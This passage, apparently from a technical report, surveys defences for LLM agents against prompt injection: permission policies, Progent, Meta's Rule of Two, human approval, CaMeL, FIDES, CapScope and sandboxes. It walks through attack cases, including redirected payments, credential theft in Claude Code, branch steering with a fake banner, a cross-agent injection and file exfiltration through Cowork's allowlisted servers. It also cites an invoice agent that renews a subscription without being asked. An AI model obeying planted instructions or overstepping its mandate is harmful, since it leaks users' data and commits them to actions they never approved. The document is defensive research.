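A banking task in AgentDojo shows why a list of permitted tools is not enough. The agent reads a landlord's notice and updates the user's standing rent payment. An attacker has planted text in the notice telling the agent to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule based on the tool's name has to allow both or block both. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculated that a list of exactly the tools each task needed would still allow 99 of the benchmark's 609 attacks. A list that also specified the exact arguments for each tool would allow one, but they wrote that list from the benchmark's own answers, which no real defence has.

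Read-only access needs checking over time, because an update may let a tool write as well as read. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to block new actions until someone has reviewed them. Reading can also send data out, as when ZombieAgent leaked text through its choice of web addresses to open.

An agent with its own identity doesn't have to inherit all of its user's permissions. The reviewer in the Azure DevOps attack had access to two projects, but her agent could have had an identity limited to one. A separate identity would also let the company distinguish the agent's actions from the reviewer's in logs and revoke the agent's access without locking her out.

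OpenAI describes a way to narrow access further for each task. The company issues a token that records who started the task and what it is for. The agent's software exchanges that token for short-lived credentials, each for one resource and action. GitHub can already do part of this by issuing tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). A token like that, stolen from Cline in early February, would have expired by February 17. But an hour is long enough for an automated attack, and shorter periods need a service that can cancel tokens immediately or one that sits between the agent and GitHub.

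A credential broker can make authenticated requests for an agent without giving it the credential. When the agent asks to fetch an issue, for example, the broker checks the request, adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the answer. The credential never enters the model's context or the agent's machine, so no injection can make the agent reveal it. The broker has to run where the agent's commands can't reach it, or an attacker could take the credential from the broker instead. A simpler kind of broker keeps the permanent secret but gives the agent temporary tokens, which an attacker can still steal. OpenAI points out that these tokens stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them, even after the broker stops issuing new ones.

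Narrow permissions also tend to grow. An owner may approve one small addition after another, each reasonable, until the agent has far more access than any task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* recommends that owners review these additions over time.

### Progent, a policy language for tool calls

Progent is software that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against a policy. The policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. For the weekly to-do email, it ends up with four rules:

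| Tool | When the agent may use it |
|---|---|
| Search emails | For the sender and subject that the user named |
| Get Slack details | Always |
| Read emails | For the 20 most recent |
| Send a Slack message | To the user's own account |

Progent blocks every call that matches no rule. In the example, one of the 20 emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If the agent obeys, it calls the email-sending tool, which has no rule. Progent blocks the call and returns an error, and the agent can still post the summary.

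In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before any outside text arrives. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes. If the new policy allows no calls that the old one didn't, Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. To identify expansions, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not.

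In the example, adding the three tools that the to-do email calls for expands the agent's permissions, while restricting Slack messages to the user's own account narrows them. An injection may fool the model into proposing a rule for sending email, but that would also expand the permissions, so the model can't grant it alone. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only stay the same or shrink.

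Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent had little effect on the agent's ability to do its work on either benchmark. Most attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules stopped all the ASB attacks.

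The researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so those results do not test the guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval. The low attack rate therefore came partly from the model proposing good policies. On AgentDojo, the first policy without updates let through 2.5% of attacks. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks got through. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

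Each of those few decisions can be difficult because legitimate and malicious expansions both come from the text of an email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results could lead Progent to loosen its own policy, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The approval step prevents the first problem only if the approver rejects malicious expansions.

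Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions. For example, if planted text nudges a shopping agent towards one brand, the agent's purchase is still permitted. Progent doesn't check what the agent tells its user either.

### How much privilege the defences leave open

An attack can fail because the defence blocked it or because the agent never tried it. Sharma and colleagues separated the two by testing the defence on calls the agent had not made. For each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, they generated calls the task didn't need and recorded which ones the defence allowed. They weighted each call by the harm it could do, from 1 for reading the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. They measured the excess privilege left open as the total weight of the unneeded calls the defence allowed, divided by the total weight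 of all the unneeded calls tested.

The table shows results for four defences that relied on Claude Sonnet 5 for their decisions. It leaves out a fifth, CaMeL, which tracks where data came from.

| Defence | Excess privilege left open | Attacks it would allow | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant, which judges each call against the user's request | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6%, 74.2% |
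| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A, which writes one policy per task | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4%, 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A left agents with almost the same excess privilege, but agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent. A defence that lets agents complete fewer tasks therefore does not necessarily leave them with less excess privilege. The first three defences are too close to rank by excess privilege because their margins of error overlap. Progent's figure counts each call only at the earliest point where it was tested. The figure falls to 3.4% when calls are counted at every step, because the policy tightens as the agent works.

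Even a policy that limits arguments can allow wrong values. In the rent task, the correct new payment was 1,200, but Progent would also have allowed 0.01. The new amount depended on the increase announced in the landlord's notice, so a policy written only from the user's request couldn't specify it.

Auto mode did worst on this measure partly because it isn't designed to block every action a task doesn't need. Its classifier reviews each call and blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The researchers also had to get Claude Code to attempt each call before auto mode would judge it, so its results cover fewer calls.

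The method relies on the researchers' own rules for what a task needs. The benchmark's built-in checks confirmed only 27% of the labels.

### The Agents Rule of Two

A designer can also apply least privilege before writing any detailed policy. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on October 31, lists three properties that an agent may have:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
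- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. Meta credits Willison's lethal trifecta as an inspiration, but property C is broader than the trifecta's "external communication" because it includes any change the agent can make.

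Meta's main example is an email assistant. If it reads mail only from trusted senders, it lacks property A. If it works in a test environment with no real data, it lacks B. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or if a person has to check each draft, Meta counts it as lacking C. An agent may also change which properties it has during a session. It could begin by browsing the web without private data and then gain access to internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate externally.

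Critics object that two properties are enough to cause harm. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost, describes a diagram accompanying the rule that labeled the overlap of any two properties "Safe". But an agent with A and C can read a stranger's instructions and act on them. The agent that followed the calendar note needed only those two properties to delete a file. Meta could reply that the shared drive was a sensitive system, so the agent had all three. But then "sensitive" has to include anything an attacker might damage, and few useful agents with A and C would lack B.

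The other two pairs are also risky. An agent with A and B can give its user a false summary of private records after reading a poisoned page. An agent with B and C can do damage without any attacker, as OpenClaw did when a routine security check left nobody able to reach the system. In its text, which is more cautious than its diagram, Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and says that it supplements rather than replaces least privilege.

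The rule applies to one session at a time, so memory that carries over between sessions leaves a gap, just as checking the lethal trifecta one component at a time does. A session without access to private data may save a note from a poisoned page, and a later session with access to private data may load it. A designer can close the gap by treating the agent's memory as untrustworthy input whenever an earlier session had property A.

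### Which actions need a person

Human approval was a form of access control before agents existed. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, so that a person has a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

OpenAI recommends requiring approval for changes to live systems, movement of sensitive data, and significant financial or external actions. In its example, an agent that processes invoices detects that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The agent may be allowed to pay that supplier that amount, but renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A rule that new commitments need approval would stop the renewal even when a payment limit wouldn't.

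The person approving an action also needs enough information to judge it. OpenAI advises showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because the name of a familiar service reveals little. A request to approve an email should show the recipient and the text. Approval cannot protect data that the agent has already read and sent by another route.

Approval is less useful when users get too many requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably safe. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them it was about approvals. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

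The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after at least 50 earlier requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic ran the study to support making auto mode the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own computers or code. That doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, since they had just as little to lose at the start.

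Auto mode's 89% is consistent with its poor result in Ajar because the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test were meant to be obvious, while many of the calls in Ajar looked ordinary and were wrong only for the task at hand. A careful attacker would also make a call look ordinary.

People did better in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where agents attempted actions that went beyond their tasks. Participants who had to approve each action let through 40.3% of the excessive ones. Other participants wrote permission policies in advance and were asked about some of the remaining actions, and they approved 66.8% of the excessive ones they were asked about. In an initial sample of 94 people, policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action, although only 16 of the 94 wrote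 policies. Writing policies in advance reduces interruptions, but the policies these participants wrote weren't very good.

Users may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users presumably reject some plans for being poor rather than for security reasons, so the gap doesn't show that they would notice an attack in a plan.

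### The trust prompt

Some coding tools ask the developer once, when she opens a project, whether she trusts it. Gal Weizman of the security company Forever argues that this question is useless because an agent can do very little in a project the developer hasn't trusted, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code*, which quotes him, describes flaws in five coding tools. In three of them, a file in a malicious project could read the rest of the disk after one click. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports, saying the developer would already have trusted the project.

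Weizman gives no figures for how many people accept the trust prompt, but Anthropic's data on other permission requests make his claim plausible. The prompt is also weak because developers must answer it before they have had a chance to examine the project with the tool, and refusing means losing the features they opened the tool to use. His phrase "zero protection" is probably too strong, since a developer who already suspects a project can refuse and still read its files.

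For everyone else, acceptance is a weak reason to leave a flaw unfixed, because agreeing to work on a project doesn't mean agreeing to give its files access to every password on the computer. A tool could open new projects with read-only access to the project folder and ask for more access when the agent first needs it. The developer would then know what she was approving and why.

### What the bug-fixing agent can still reach

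The fictional company's agent needs to read public issues, edit the code in one repository, run the tests and propose a fix. OpenAI sets similar limits for a coding agent that fixes a bug in a private repository. That agent may open a draft pull request but not merge it. The repository's own rules block unapproved software components, even if planted text causes the agent to try to add one.

Permission to run the tests is difficult to restrict safely. The agent can edit the code that the tests run, so a hijacked agent can write any program into the project and start it with a permitted call. Removing the shell or restricting the test tool's arguments doesn't prevent this, so the protection has to come from limiting what the test machine can reach.

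The company therefore moves the tests to a separate machine with no cloud role and no stored secrets, which removes the link in the graph between the build machine and the cloud. The agent gets its own identity. A broker on another machine fetches issues and opens draft pull requests, using a GitHub token that lasts an hour and covers one repository. Only a person can merge a change or publish a release.

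If a malicious issue hijacks the agent, the attacker can still reach:

- the source code in that repository, and everything else on the test machine;
- the proposed fix, which may contain a flaw that the reviewer misses;
- the text of the pull request, where the agent could publish private code if outsiders can read it;
- other automated jobs that start when a pull request opens, along with any credentials those jobs use;
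- outside servers, if the test machine has an internet connection.

The secret store is out of reach unless one of those other jobs can open it. The releases are still reachable, though less directly than before, because a malicious change that a reviewer approves will go out to customers as usual. If the code is private, the agent also has all three of Meta's properties, so the reviewer provides the supervision that the rule requires. A tired reviewer is then the weakest part of the design, so the company should reserve her attention for code changes rather than routine commands.

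### When every call is allowed

Most of these controls check one call at a time, so they can permit a harmful sequence. Suppose a policy allows 20 calls, and its author has checked that each is reasonable. The policy also allows all 3.2 million (20⁵) five-call sequences made from them. Nobody has checked those sequences, and some may do harm, as the attacks built from individually harmless tool calls did.

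Deng and colleagues demonstrated a different kind of sequence on OpenClaw, splitting an attack into steps that each looked benign but together assembled a chain of scripts. Running the chain used up the machine's resources and disrupted its services.

OpenAI recommends testing capabilities in combination as well as alone. It singles out access to sensitive data combined with the ability to send external messages, and shell access combined with unrestricted internet access. Twenty capabilities form 190 pairs, which a security team could review, and 1,140 groups of three, which would take much longer. The team can then remove one capability from each dangerous pair or require approval when an agent tries to use both.

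Progent can do part of this because its policy changes during a task. After the agent reads a private file, the policy could drop the permission to post in public. But it will do so only if the model that proposes the changes detects the danger, and tightening the policy at the wrong moment can block legitimate calls. Sharma and colleagues found 16 calls that Progent allowed at one point in a task and refused at another, although the task could legitimately have used them at both.

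A fixed rule such as "post nothing in public that came from a private file" would not depend on the model's judgement. To enforce it, the harness would have to track where each piece of data came from, and a list of permitted calls does not include that information.

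## Keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

A harness that tracks where each piece of data came from can do more than filter single calls. It can prevent an attacker's text from determining which privileged action runs, even when the attacker fools the model. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard, so each of their six design patterns limits what an agent can do.

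### Fixing the plan first

The simplest pattern, the action selector, uses the model only to match a request to an action on a fixed list. A customer-service bot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. The model never sees the results of these actions, so nothing in them can influence it.

Plan-then-execute lets the agent use tool results, but it must choose its actions before reading them. When a user asks her agent to send today's schedule to her boss, the agent commits to reading today's calendar and then emailing the boss before it reads any outside data. The harness allows only those steps. A poisoned calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email, because the model writes the body after reading the entry. The calendar note that got an agent to delete a file would fail here because a plan for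 moving a meeting contains no deletion.

Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines it for agents as keeping tool calls within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan may contain branches, such as sending nothing if the calendar is empty. Untrusted data can then affect which branch the agent takes but can't create a new one.

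Two other patterns limit how untrusted data can affect the agent. In map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't make the agent open other files. Context minimisation removes text from the model's context once it is no longer needed. For example, if a customer tries to talk a sales bot into a discount, the system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply.

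### Two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the agent between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but all untrusted text goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model stores its answers under names such as "email-summary-1", and the privileged model can have the harness display or send email-summary-1 without receiving its contents.

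Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a flaw that Willison (2025) acknowledges was new to him in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the task correctly, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then sends the document to the attacker.

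### One request through CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind designed CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

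Suppose a user opens an email from a supplier and tells her agent, "Send the report to the address in this email." Only she and two colleagues may read the report. The privileged model sees her request but not the email, and writes a program with four steps:

| Step | Source of the result | Who may read the result | Policy decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the email | Outside sender | The user and the sender | Allow |
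| Have the quarantined model extract an address | Outside sender, inherited from the email | The user and the sender | Allow |
| Fetch the report | The user's files | The user and two colleagues | Allow |
| Send the report to the address | No result | No result | Deny, because an outsider supplied the address and its owner may not read the report |

If hidden text in the email makes the quarantined model return an attacker's address, the attacker controls only the value of one variable, because the program has no step for following other instructions in the email. The system refuses to send the report at the fourth step, before the email tool runs.

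The policy would also refuse the supplier's real address. The user asked the agent to use whatever address was in the email, but the label can't show whether the quarantined model copied it faithfully. In Willison's account, the system can send without asking if the user's policies already mark the address as trusted, and otherwise ask her to approve it. Checking one address is easier than judging a shell command. But requiring approval for every new correspondent may make her less attentive, as frequent requests seemed to do in Anthropic's study of approvals.

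CaMeLoT checks the program before it runs. It converts the program into a model of every path that execution could take, and checks each path against rules such as "never send a message to an untrusted recipient". The report program would fail that rule before the agent opened the email, because the code already shows where the address will come from. The privileged model then gets a description of the failure and can try to write a better plan. A rule that depends on the address itself, such as whether the user trusts it, can only be checked when the program runs. CaMeLoT also assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it blocks some safe plans.

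### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives every piece of data a trust label and a secrecy label. Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is. The secrecy label lists permitted readers, and combined data keeps only the readers that all its sources share. If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

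FIDES can enforce two basic rules. The agent may make a consequential tool call only if trusted data led to it. It may send data to a channel, such as a group chat, only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. The second rule alone doesn't stop an injection, but it limits the damage, since a hijacked agent could send the report only to the two colleagues.

CaMeL writes the whole program in advance, while the FIDES planner chooses one action at a time and can base each choice on the results it has seen. When a result is less trusted or more secret than what the planner has already read, FIDES hides it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. In the report request example, FIDES would hide the email and then the extracted address. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the call at the same point as CaMeL, but could still accept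 untrusted text in the message body.

The planner can also ask an isolated model a question about hidden data and require the answer in a fixed format. A policy may let an untrusted yes or no influence an action because it carries only one bit. An attacker can flip the answer but can't use it to write an address. However, ten such answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so an attacker has more influence over a task that asks many yes-or-no questions.

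### What the benchmarks show

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. FIDES stopped all of them with suitable policies. Practical attacks still worked when its policy checks were off, so hiding data alone was not enough.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on models from 2024. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o and 16% more using o1. The basic agent does poorly under these policies because the first untrusted email makes its entire context untrusted. Without policy enforcement, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent, which is a rough measure of how much its extra machinery reduces task completion.

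Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models in 2026. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents, each running CaMeL, under an orchestrator that gave them instructions. They also built a version called multi-CaMeL, which protects the messages between agents. Each attack success rate comes from 949 cases:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
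| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers used no data policies, so these results come from control-flow integrity alone. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, which suggests that the benchmark's attacks depend on adding an action and that the benchmark hardly tests attacks that corrupt a value, such as an address.

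On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average drop for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, was 13.4 points. A company using GPT-5.5 with CaMeL would therefore complete fewer tasks, and AgentDojo couldn't measure any added protection because the model already resisted every attack in that benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against the model.

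### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks that got past CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a user asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. CaMeL hid the records from the orchestrator's planner, but the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into a message to a notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message as its user's request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

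The system as a whole did not follow a plan based on trusted input, even though each agent followed a plan based on input it considered trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted tool will have this problem on some request.

Multi-CaMeL splits each message into an instruction that the receiving planner reads and a set of values hidden from it. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their labels as they move between agents. This lowered performance on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

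### Agents that operate a screen

A planner that can't see the screen has to anticipate what may appear on it. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write branches for events such as a cookie banner or a login page. A quarantined vision model identifies what is on the screen, and the program runs the matching branch. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with five calls and 52 lines for AgentDojo tasks.

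They tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, could complete 109 of the tasks without isolation. The isolated agent completed 31 of those on its first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The paper's headline figure of 57% is the five-attempt result. Achieving that rate in practice would require a way to identify the successful attempt, and failed attempts on a real account could leave unwanted changes behind.

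The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A FIDES version, which consults the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this overhead an obstacle for agents that must respond quickly.

An attacker can still exploit the branches in an agent's plan, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan included a step to deal with cookie banners, so the vision model located the fake one and the agent clicked it, which took the agent to the attacker's site even though every action was in the plan. Data policies are hard to apply to clicks, because a click at certain coordinates may close a banner or buy something. The researchers tried checking the screenshot against the page's code and asking another model to confirm each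 click, but attacks got past both.

### Coding agents

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contain. Summarising three emails and sending the summary meets this definition, but "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" does not, because the planner must read the list to know which tools it needs. Debugging is not data-independent either, because an agent with a shell reads an error message to learn which file to open, then reads that file to learn what to try next.

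Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) therefore relax the separation in *Twin Agent*. One agent reads the bug report and sends short hints to a second agent, which can run commands but never sees the report. They report that this prevented attacks while the agents still completed most of their work. But the protection relies on the observation that attacks on the best current models need long texts, rather than on a strict barrier. A short hint could still be harmful, such as one to install a particular package. The second agent also reads the repository and the output of its commands, so an injection in either reaches it directly.

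Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, fix an agent's permissions, rather than its plan, in advance. Their system, CapScope, shows a model the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need, and the harness freezes that list. Each sub-agent gets only the permissions on the list that its job requires. If a poisoned test prints an official-looking instruction to replace a signing key in the source code, the sub-agent running the tests reads it but has no permission to edit source files.

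In 75 runs on five repair tasks, the attacker's action took place three times with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 times under three less restrictive setups. Agents completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 with the others, which is a small difference, though five tasks are a narrow test. CapScope also doesn't track data, so the test-running sub-agent could repeat the notice in its report, and an agent with permission to edit the key might then act on it.

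The fictional company could give its bug-fixing agent a fixed plan: read the issue, have a quarantined model write a patch, run the tests and open a draft pull request. A stranger who wrote the issue couldn't add a step, but could still corrupt the patch, which the tests would then run. The patch's label would show that a stranger influenced it, but a policy against running such code would prevent the agent from testing any fix.

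### What the guarantees cover

| Design | What the attacker can't do | What this depends on | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | Add a tool call that the plan doesn't contain | Only trusted text shapes the plan, and the harness enforces it | Corrupt arguments and summaries, or steer between branches |
| CaMeL with data policies | Also use a value in a way that a policy forbids | Correct labels, and policies that cover every harmful use | Corrupt any value that the policies let through |
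| FIDES with both rules | Trigger a consequential call with untrusted data, or send secret data directly to an unauthorised reader | Correct labels, and a correct list of consequential tools | Mislead the user in a summary, or flip an answer that a policy accepts |
| CapScope | Make an agent call a tool outside its frozen permissions | The harness checks every call, and file names contain no injection | Misuse the permissions the agent has, including permission to run tests |

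None of these designs guarantees that the agent's answers are accurate. A poisoned email can still falsify a summary that only the user reads. This requires no forbidden tool call, but the user may act on it.

FIDES's secrecy guarantee covers only direct flows of data. If an agent orders flowers whenever a private medical note mentions an operation, the florist can infer the operation from the order, even though no text from the note leaves the system. Blocking every such inference would stop an agent from using most outside tools once it has read anything private. The guarantee also does not cover timing and other indirect signals.

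Someone must also write the policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues name this as an important limitation of CaMeL, along with the burden of approvals. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features CaMeL's interpreter inherits from Python, such as error handling, make strong guarantees about information flow hard to prove.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text, which avoids the need for a separate release policy. The real agent is secure if an injection makes it reveal nothing that the imaginary agent wouldn't reveal in response to some input. For example, an assistant that sends the user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting is secure even if an injection triggers the reply, but not if an injection can also make it send a password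 reset code.

Dongol used proof-checking software to show that one simple rule achieves this for any fixed plan. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the harness must permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call, that whether the model obeys it doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. If the harness withdraws the tools later, the agent could read an email and then a secret while it can still send messages, and an injection in the email could make it send the secret.

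Approvals can leave a similar gap. Suppose a user approves a reply, but the harness applies that approval to the next message, whatever it contains. An injection can then send private data first, using up the approval so that the user's reply never goes out. Tying the approval to the exact text and recipient prevents the theft, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matched the reply.

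Dongol's results cover only leaks, so they don't apply to an injection that deletes files without revealing anything. They also exclude agents in which the model chooses each call as it goes, including most coding agents with a shell, because there is no fixed plan to compare such agents with.

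## Sandboxing

A sandbox applies the same limits whichever command a coding agent runs, so it doesn't require the agent to have a fixed plan. Coding agents rarely have one, because the model chooses each command based on the result of the last one.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test from February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked for help running it in Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the machine's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The employee ran it, and in 25 runs of the same prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The instructions came from the user, so Claude had no reason to give them lower priority, and a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Only a limit on Claude's access, such as keeping the credentials file out of reach or blocking the outgoing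 request, would have stopped the theft.

Evaluators of a sandbox should assume that the attacker chooses every command. The attacker can then do anything the sandbox allows, in any order and as often as he likes.

### Processes, containers and virtual machines

A program sends requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and connect to the network. A process sandbox is a set of rules that the kernel applies to one program and everything it starts. The program still runs on the user's system, where the user's real files are stored, but the kernel blocks requests that break the rules.

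A container gives programs their own files and their own view of the network and of other running programs, but those programs still use the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. A program called a hypervisor isolates the virtual machine from the host.

| Type | What it shares with the host | Cost | What a flaw would expose |
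|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, installed programs and all files that the rules allow | Almost no delay, but some tools don't work under the rules | A missing rule exposes the user's files, and a kernel flaw can expose the whole machine |
| Container | The kernel and any folders the owner connects | A short start-up, and someone has to install the tools the agent needs | A kernel flaw can expose the host and its other containers |
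| Virtual machine | The hardware, the hypervisor and any folders the owner connects | The longest start-up and its own share of memory | A hypervisor flaw can expose the host |

The type of isolation matters less than what the owner gives the sandbox access to. A virtual machine that can open the user's whole home folder exposes more than a process sandbox limited to one project, even if the hypervisor has no flaws.

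Anthropic uses all three types. When Claude runs code for a chat on its website, it uses a container on the company's servers. The container runs under gVisor, software that handles most of a program's requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. Claude Code uses a process sandbox on the developer's machine. Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic chose the stronger boundary for Cowork because most office workers can't judge a shell command the way a developer often can.

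The first version of Cowork ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't report the problem. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says this barely affected security, because the virtual machine still limits what the code can do. But in the original design, no program on the host could exempt the agent from those limits. The host now runs a program that acts on the model's output, so security also depends on that program working correctly.

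Isolation also hides the agent from defenders. Companies often run software that monitors each computer for suspicious activity, but a virtual machine looks like one opaque program to that software. Anthropic lets administrators collect Cowork's logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Why files and networks need limits together

To steal a secret, a hijacked agent has to read it and then send it out. Blocking either step completely would prevent the theft, but a useful agent needs to read some files and usually needs to reach some sites, so file and network limits both leave gaps. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced Claude Code's sandbox, argues that neither limit works without the other.

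If a sandbox restricts only network access, the agent's commands can still read every key on the machine, and one gap in the network rules lets an attacker steal them. The attacker can also delete files, which needs no network. Worse, the attacker can get around the network limit by changing a file that a program outside the sandbox will run later, such as a terminal's startup file, because that program has a normal internet connection.

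If a sandbox restricts only file access, the keys may be safe, but the project's source code is not, because the agent has to read it. The attacker can also download more tools and send the agent new instructions.

### Allowlists and permitted sites

An outbound allowlist names the sites that a sandboxed program may contact. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes traffic on. The proxy checks the name of the requested site against the list and refuses the connection if it isn't there, according to Anthropic's documentation.

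Since version 2.1.284, the proxy has also refused domain names that resolve only to local addresses, even if they are allowed. These include the address where a cloud machine obtains its temporary credentials. But by default the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can check the site's name but not what the command sends there. Anthropic warns that a program might exploit this by giving the name of an allowed site while connecting to another one.

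An attacker may not need to disguise the destination of stolen data. In January 2026, the security company Prompt Armor showed that a malicious file could make Cowork leak a user's documents through Anthropic's own servers (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). These servers were on Cowork's allowlist because Cowork has to contact them to use the model, but they also accept file uploads from any customer. The malicious file contained instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude uploaded the user's files to that account, and the proxy let the upload through because it correctly found the destination on the allowlist.

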